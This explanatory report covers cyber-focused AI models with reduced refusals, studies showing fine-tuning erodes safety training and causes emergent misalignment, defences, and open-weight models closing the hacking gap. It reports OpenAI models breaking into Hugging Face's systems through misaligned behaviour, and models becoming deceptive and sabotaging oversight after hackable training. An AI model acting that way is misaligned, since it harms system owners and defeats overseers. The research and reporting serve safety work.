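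OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber more permissive and also trained it to be better at security work, but the gains were uneven. The new model beat Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack in a closed environment. It also did better than Sol at finding unknown flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol scored higher on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model's shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits, when agents had the standard 300 turns, though doubling the turns narrowed the gap.

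If a customer switched from Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber and began producing more working exploits, these figures would not show how much of the increase came from fewer refusals and how much from greater skill. Comparing the two cyber models is even harder because they derive from different general-purpose models. Comparing Sol with and without its outer filters is cleanest because the weights are the same.

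A model can also become more capable without becoming correspondingly more permissive. OpenAI reports that Sol finished a simulated 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But Sol completes only 1.5% of the advanced requests, far fewer than the cyber model from the weaker GPT-5.5 generation.

Sol came first on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, even though it declines 98% of advanced security requests when OpenAI measures refusals directly. It could hardly have led the test if it had refused most of the tasks, so how often it complies must depend heavily on how and where someone sets the task. The 2% completion rate comes from one collection of requests and may not hold for another.

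OpenAI's official risk ratings do not reflect the change in willingness. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it grades dangerous capabilities, the company rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cybersecurity, below the top grade of "Critical", although one complied with 1.5% of advanced requests and the other with 95%. Three days before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "Critical". The Next Web reasonably finds the two decisions consistent, since the framework grades what a model can do and does not determine who may use it.

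### One model, two products: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had separated a model from its safeguards more completely in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with identical weights. In its launch announcement, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on its tests, confirms that the two share weights and describes them as configurations of one model.

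Fable 5 went on general release. Its classifiers redirect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The app notifies the user when this happens, which in early data was in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

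When Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on the company's hacking tests. With the fallback switched on, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as exploit development, and its entire lead over Fable 5 comes from differences in the system around the weights.

Anyone making an assurance claim about such a model therefore has to specify the system as well as the weights. Fable 5's hacking score measures the model together with its classifiers and a second model that steps in. Anyone who took that score as the ability of the weights alone would badly underestimate the ability available to a Mythos 5 customer, or to a thief who stole the weights. Anthropic reduces this danger by stating which configuration it used for each test.

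Some findings carry over from one configuration to the other. Classifiers only block skills the model already has, so Mythos 5's scores are a reasonable guide to the most that the underlying model could do for a Fable 5 user who got past the filters. Anthropic reasons similarly about alignment. It found low levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is sound for the great majority of sessions, in which Fable 5's own weights produce every answer. In the others, Opus 4.8 writes some of the answers, so the inference depends partly on Opus 4.8's alignment. Anthropic had tested that model too and found it about as well behaved as Mythos 5.

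The tighter configuration is not safer in every respect, because far more people use it. With the model on general release, Anthropic had to consider that it might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments, risks that had not applied to the restricted Mythos Preview. Filters on hacking and biology do little to prevent either.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed how Fable 5 handled requests about building advanced AI systems.

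Anthropic used another version of the model for its expert biology trials and some of its automated biology tests. This was an earlier snapshot with its safeguards against harmful requests removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The company expected the snapshot's dangerous skills to match those of the finished Mythos 5, which is plausible, but it did not compare the two directly.

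Anthropic also acknowledges that safeguards that stay on its servers have limits. It judged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological skills without the filters, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe that such states were prioritizing this.

Less of the assurance about Sol carries over to GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI changed the weights. The company tested the new model's hacking skills before launch and promised a full system card later. Until then, evidence that Sol behaves well was only indirect evidence about how GPT-5.6-Cyber behaves.

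### Why defenders want fewer refusals

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Someone who has patched a server may need a working exploit to test the patch, and a model that refuses to write exploits can't help them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The Next Web describes an open letter that about 100 security researchers signed when the US government restricted Fable 5. They argued that the restriction took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. Their first claim is stronger than their second, because Anthropic's own assessment was that models of this class can make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper.

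OpenAI's best evidence of a benefit comes from Chrome, where its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the browser that runs websites' code. They reported both to Google, which issued a fix. The company also reports three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system, all unnamed while it works with others to fix them. The security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, reports that the model took less than a day to finish some jobs that its predecessors had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

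These are real results, but OpenAI has not reported whether Sol, through Daybreak Blue, could have found the same flaws, so it is hard to know how much the defenders gained from fewer refusals and how much from a better model.

The case for broad access depends on timing. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders therefore have a chance to repair software first, though that chance may shrink as attacking skills improve. Nobody can show that OpenAI picked the best moment, but people can count how many of the flaws have been fixed and how long each fix took, so The Next Web goes slightly too far in calling this a reasonable bet that nobody can falsify. The count matters because a list of 400 vulnerabilities protects no one until somebody writes the patches and users install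 them. SQ Magazine reports that OpenAI also sees the hard part shifting from finding flaws to fixing them before attackers exploit them.

Anthropic now also lets the general public use Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it had previously blocked.

### Vetting, monitoring and account controls

OpenAI's trusted access depends mostly on who is asking, whereas a refusal depends on what they ask. Daybreak applicants have to prove their identity, make legal declarations and accept limits on what they use the models for, and OpenAI monitors their activity. Because a stolen account would give a thief the permissive model, OpenAI required individual members to log in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices, from 1 September 2026. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread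 across many harmless-looking requests.

Customers never receive the weights. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Daybreak Red* lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so customers cannot train away the remaining refusals. OpenAI can also close an account or withdraw the model.

Access still spreads beyond the people OpenAI has checked. Axios reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build the models into security products and use them in work for clients. OpenAI then relies partly on those firms to ensure that their customers use the models only as permitted.

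Vetting users also does little to stop an agent from acting in misaligned ways. An honest user with a verified identity can start an agent that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment". It advises customers to run these agents in isolated environments, specify which systems they may touch, and use an automatic reviewer that can block dangerous actions.

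The warning came after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to misaligned behaviour by an internal research model, so reduced refusals were not the whole cause. In a later test, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

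OpenAI launched its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) identifies it as a version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained the model to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Unlike a refusal, this constraint is meant to let the model do hazardous work when an authorised user asks, but only on systems the user is entitled to test. OpenAI also limited access, at first offering the model to only a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

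## What fine-tuning did to the safety training of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI deliberately trained its cyber models to refuse less, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. A company that fine-tunes a model usually wants it to summarise calls or answer customers in a house style, and expects it to stay as safe as the original.

That expectation was wrong for two models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They made one pass through each collection.

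The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI forbid, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
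| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with about one harmful request in eighteen before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, and nearly one in three afterward. Both it and Llama 2 still did not fully comply with most of the requests, so fine-tuning on harmless data weakened their safety training without removing it. Fine-tuning intended to remove safety training weakens it much more, and takes only a few examples and very little money.

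Fine-tuning seemed to weaken refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than others in both models, perhaps because the developers' safety data covered those subjects less well. A customer who checked only a few requests about violence could easily have missed this. Qi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot for high school students, whose maker trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions.

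### Why refusals are fragile

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, θ, to make the answers in the training examples more probable. It minimises L(θ) = −Σ log p(a | u; θ), where u is a user's request and a is the answer the trainer wants. The formula has no term that rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so training will make a change that weakens refusals if it also makes the wanted answers more probable.

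The formula explains why refusals have no protection, but not why they should be lost sooner than the model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry. Qi and others proposed in a 2024 paper that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Since the model chooses each token based on those before it, a reply that opens with an apology continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" continues helpfully, much as it would have without safety training. Datasets such as Alpaca consist largely of answers that start helping immediately, so training on them could change those opening words.

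Another idea concerns activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a request. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations, meaning one pattern of values across the list. If so, a small disturbance to that pattern could weaken refusals on every subject at once while leaving most other skills intact.

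Ji and colleagues propose a third mechanism, which they call elasticity. Pre-training uses vastly more text than post-training and shapes the model much more. When further training disturbs the weights, the model first loses the behaviour it learned in post-training and moves back towards the base model. Elasticity should affect anything learned in post-training, including politeness, formatting and refusals.

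### Tests of these explanations

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what fine-tuning on harmless data changes in a model. They gave extra safety training to some copies of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), then fine-tuned every copy on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. The figures below show how often each copy complied with harmful requests.

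| Model | Extra safety training | Before | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% |

These losses are far larger than those of 2023, partly because the training was more aggressive. Qi and colleagues had already found that settings which change the weights more at each step do more damage. The rows that start at 0% are the most worrying, because a perfect score before fine-tuning was almost no help in predicting the score afterwards. For Qwen2.5, the copies with extra safety training ended up slightly worse than the copy without it.

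Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples also lowered Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 14 points, but lowered Qwen2.5's by only about 5. The paper describes the loss of general skill as mild, which fits Qwen2.5 better than Llama 3.1. Both models still lost far more safety than knowledge.

Ordinary fine-tuning examples are enough to damage safety training, though removing the worst ones may reduce the damage. An older explanation is that a few bad examples cause it. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve the result, and some harmless-looking examples have gradients that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. It still complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests, depending on the copy and the selection method.

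To test whether fine-tuning had removed the model's ability to refuse, the researchers examined how it chose its first word. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score of any complying word from the highest score of any refusing word, such as one that begins an apology. A positive difference means the refusing word scored higher. In the safe model, the difference became positive in the last layers. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusing still rose through the network, but the score for complying rose earlier and higher. The fine-tuned model apparently still detected that the request was harmful, but complied anyway.

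The effect of repairs supports this reading. Training on 10 safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples had damaged the model, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Forcing the reply to open with an apology, without retraining, cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama copy and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This is good evidence that refusals depend on the first few words, because an apology adds no new knowledge about what is dangerous.

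Two of the paper's other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer is the last step before the model picks a word, so replacing all its activations was almost certain to transfer the choice. The paper also found that refusals had become 11 times more sensitive to small changes in part of that layer. This may be an effect of the lost refusals rather than their cause, since the measure grows as the probability of refusing falls.

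The paper does not settle the question of elasticity either. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on science questions, then compared its skill at them with its refusals. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, its science score fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%. This does not show that refusals are more fragile than other things learned late, because Llama 3.1 already scored 92.6% before it was trained on the science questions.

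Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked instead at the data that developers use for safety training. They hypothesized that a model's refusals break more easily when this data resembles the data a customer later uses for fine-tuning. They built their own chat models from the Llama 2 base and trained them to refuse with 5,000 safety examples. For some models they chose the examples most similar to the later task, and for others the least similar, judging similarity by a model's internal activity.

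Before fine-tuning, these models gave harmful answers about 7% of the time. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate rose to 44.7% for models whose safety data was similar to the fine-tuning data and 39.7% for those whose safety data was dissimilar. After fine-tuning on summaries of chat messages, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. Similarity thus had a much smaller effect than fine-tuning itself, though the gap on Alpaca grew to about ten points when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Without mixing, a model trained on all 7,700 available safety examples had a rate of 32.3% after Alpaca, lower than with either the similar or the dissimilar data, so a developer might gain more from adding safety data than from selecting it by similarity.

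### Losses in published models

Laboratory experiments do not show what happens to the models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined derivatives of two small open-weight models. They scored each derivative from 0 to 100 on safety, resistance to misuse for hacking, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability.

Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower on safety, on average, than the official chat version. Excluding the base model, which had never had that safety training, the average drop was about 3 points. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average, but became much more likely to refuse harmless questions. Both groups lost about 9 points of general ability. Individual results varied widely, and one Llama derivative became 6 points safer.

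This is useful but rough evidence against the idea that every fine-tuned model has lost its refusals. The Llama chat version started with a safety score of only 55.8, so it had less room to fall. One derivative lost only 1.9 points even though its makers had deliberately removed its refusals, which suggests that the test does not detect such changes well at this size. Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models, and all three AI judges agreed on only 22% of the replies they scored.

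They also checked the single-direction idea. The refusal direction had barely moved from the original in some derivatives and had moved a long way in others, but the distance it moved predicted the overall loss poorly. Some models kept the direction almost intact and still got much worse, so a developer could not use this measurement as a substitute for testing.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

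The fine-tuned models described so far became more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also make a model give hostile or malicious answers to questions unrelated to its training data, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the model gave hostile or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

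In their controls, which Jeremiah Giordani describes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. Training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to produce it. The effect seems to have depended on training examples that gave a user flawed code without a good reason.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer. They then asked the copies 44 questions on other matters and counted replies that showed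 an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on wrong advice from any of the fields tested produced misalignment, but training on correct advice did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder to spot in a training set.

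Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before the experiment, it would answer nearly any request, and 7% of its replies counted as misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas such as dangerous answers to vulnerable users. After training on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version. Because this model had few refusals to lose, emergent misalignment cannot be just the loss of refusals. The result is also evidence against the view in the subtitle of Giordani's paper, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", at least as a complete explanation.

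The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. In this method the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, and here bad advice received a high score. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

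*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises other studies that have since found emergent misalignment after training on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. But most of this data is artificial. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary, mostly correct data is much more likely to weaken its refusals than to make it broadly misaligned.

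### Personas, or closeness to the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

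In this account, fine-tuning on bad advice teaches a model to write like a bad character, who behaves badly on every subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Such stories are part of ordinary pre-training data, so fine-tuning may only amplify something the base model had already learned.

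Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They compared the internal activity that each question produced in the original model with the average activity for the training data. The closer the two were, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers to that question were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

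This result comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions. Averaging removes much of the noise, so distance predicts the answer to any single question less well. Still, a developer can measure the distance before training begins.

When Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also tested the claim that all emergently misaligned models share one internal direction. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar, with a similarity of 0.77 out of 1, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was about zero. Removing the insecure code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even made that model more misaligned.

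The two accounts may be more compatible than Li and colleagues suggest. Features for bad characters could produce the behaviour, while a question's closeness to the training data could determine whether it triggers the behaviour. Li and colleagues' results do make it less likely that developers could catch every case by watching a single internal signal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* leaves open whether the same parts of the network are responsible in different models.

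It is also unclear how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similarly quick recoveries, but attributes most of them to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A quick recovery therefore may not survive the next round of training.

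### What a test of the new skill misses

People who fine-tune a model naturally test it on the new task, but that test can miss a severe loss of safety. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data that included some harmful examples. Its score for summarising conversations rose from 0.34 to 0.53, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 98%.

The misalignment in the fine-tuned GPT-4o was even harder to detect. A careful customer might have scanned the code it wrote and found the security flaws, but would have had no reason to ask it how to make money quickly. A standard safety test might also have missed the misalignment, because such tests mostly measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Many of the questions that exposed the problem were innocent, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

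The range of questions used to test a model also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating, they did not find broad misalignment, but the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A check for openly malicious answers would have missed both changes.

Li and colleagues' distance measure could help a developer choose test questions, since it finds those the model processes similarly to the training data, even if a person would see no connection. It would work best alongside a broad set of tests. A developer that relied on it alone would be assuming that the correlation holds for a new model and a new dataset.

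### Preventing and repairing the damage

Developers can act before, during or after fine-tuning. The simplest approach is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 safety examples added to the data, the rate rose only to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 did not lower it further (22.1%).

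Newer methods do better in their own tests, as the table shows, but most of those tests used data with harmful examples mixed in, which is a different problem from accidental damage by harmless data. The models were also small, with 1 to 27 billion weights, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about the cause may not apply to leading models either. OpenAI has long since replaced the commercial models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o3-mini with more capable ones, and the effects may not be the same size in the newer models.

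| Method | Model | Effect on safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small add-on (Guo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Harmful compliance 2.4% instead of 75.4% after 100 harmless examples; 44.8% instead of 71.2% after 5,000 | None visible; general knowledge survives better than with full training |
| Filtering the data (GradShield) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Harmful compliance 1% instead of 98% | Same score on the task; extra computing |
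| Correcting each update (SafeGrad) | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Harmful answers 4.0% instead of 49.4% | Task accuracy 93.7% instead of 94.3%; nearly four times the computing resources |
| Patching afterwards (Safety Direction Adapter) | Derivatives of Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Safety score 59.3 instead of 50.9 out of 100 | Slightly more refusals of harmless questions |

Many people already use the first method because it takes little compute. It keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which limits how much the model can change. The protection weakened as Guo and colleagues used more data, so the method suits light fine-tuning better than extensive fine-tuning.

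GradShield removes the fine-tuning examples that would do the most harm. It calculates whether training on each example would shift the model's first word in reply to a harmful request toward "Sure" or toward "I", which usually begins a refusal. This catches harmful examples that look innocent. On data designed to weaken refusals without any openly harmful text, GradShield cut harmful compliance from 75% to 1%, while filters that check the text for harmful content cut it only to between 29% and 53%, depending on the product.

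Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass of training, or a quarter of a typical job. But GradShield first trains on all the data and filters only if the resulting model fails a safety test, in which case the provider has to train a second time. Filtering hardly reduced usefulness, with scores on four other tasks ranging from 4 points better than ordinary fine-tuning to 3 points worse. When 90% of the training data was harmful, two rounds of filtering still left harmful compliance at 25%. The method also relies on the safety test being trustworthy, and Hu and colleagues do not address customers who deliberately hide harmful behaviour from that test.

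Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, keep all the data and change the training instead. At each step they compute one gradient for the customer's task and another for safety. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the first:

g′ = g − (g·s / |s|²) s

Here g is the task gradient, s is the safety gradient, and g·s is negative when they conflict. In an invented example with two weights, the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). The formula changes the task gradient to (3, 0), which keeps the progress on the task and removes the part that would undo safety. The method then adds the safety gradient to keep the model's behaviour on harmful requests close to the original's.

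This method works well against harmful examples, but it may do less to prevent accidental damage. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the two gradients on purely harmless data, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals can collapse without such conflict. The correction would seldom apply to this data, so most of the protection would have to come from the added safety gradient.

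Han and Takahashi offer a patch for organisations that download somebody else's derivative and cannot change how it was trained. They record how the original chat model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and use the difference to make a small permanent change to the derivative's weights. One version of the patch takes a minute or two to compute on a single chip and fits any derivative of the same original. The patch is meant to repair accidental losses of safety training and is not designed to withstand deliberate attempts to undo it.

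On the small Llama derivatives, the patch raised safety by 8.5 points and left general ability unchanged. RESTA, an existing method, raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly reduced needless refusals. SafetyLock, another existing method, raised it by 5.8 points but made needless refusals much worse. The best choice depends on whether an organisation is more concerned about harmful answers or needless refusals.

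The patch was harder to recommend for derivatives of a larger model, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. It raised their safety by 5.6 points but lowered their willingness to answer harmless questions by 7.6 points and their general ability by 2.5, so the average of all four scores fell slightly. It also made three of the small Llama derivatives worse overall.

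## How GLM-5.3 made a restricted capability downloadable

A developer can restrict its own model but can't stop another company from building something similar and publishing the weights. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders of important software, because it was unusually good at building cyberattacks. On 28 August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview.

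GLM-5.3 is closest to an independently built model, although Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions a claim that Z.ai distilled the previous version, GLM-5.2, from US models. GLM-5.3 is not an altered copy of Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic keeps private.

### From a restricted model to a public one

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
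| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights |
| 17 July | The US government's testing body, CAISI, publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own analysis of GLM-5.3 |
| Early October | The hosting site Hugging Face removes an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for attacks |

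Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strong across the board but strikingly good at computer security. Anthropic was less worried about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into the components of an attack and combine these into a complete exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

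Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access scheme. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would make more use of publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched.

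Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with its weights but was more cautious with GLM-5.3. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed further hardening (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). It delayed the weights by two weeks and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar trusted access to their most capable hacking models, but Z.ai's restriction was temporary from the start (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

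### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use this time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models, before anyone can download an equally skilled model and run it without monitoring.

AISI measured the lag for GLM-5.2 and for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were suited to someone with a general technical background, and the hardest eight usually require more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before V4-Pro came out.

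AISI also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. One was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which OpenAI also used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in hacking.

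AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months from these results. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run. The table gives AISI's estimates, which use each developer's advertised prices.

| Comparison | Cost per short task | Cost of a full-length network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
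| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The costs per short task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5 on these tasks, but that ratio can't be extended to harder ones, where a cheap model may need many attempts or never succeed. AISI also ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed.

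The lag figures also have limits. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. A model that stalled on a long attack may have lacked the hacking skill or lost track of its plan. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

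GLM-5.3 soon provided evidence on that question, though estimates of its lag disagree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, placed it about four months behind the best US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several hacking tests. Counted back from August, CAISI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best closed models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while Barry's puts it level with those of January or February.

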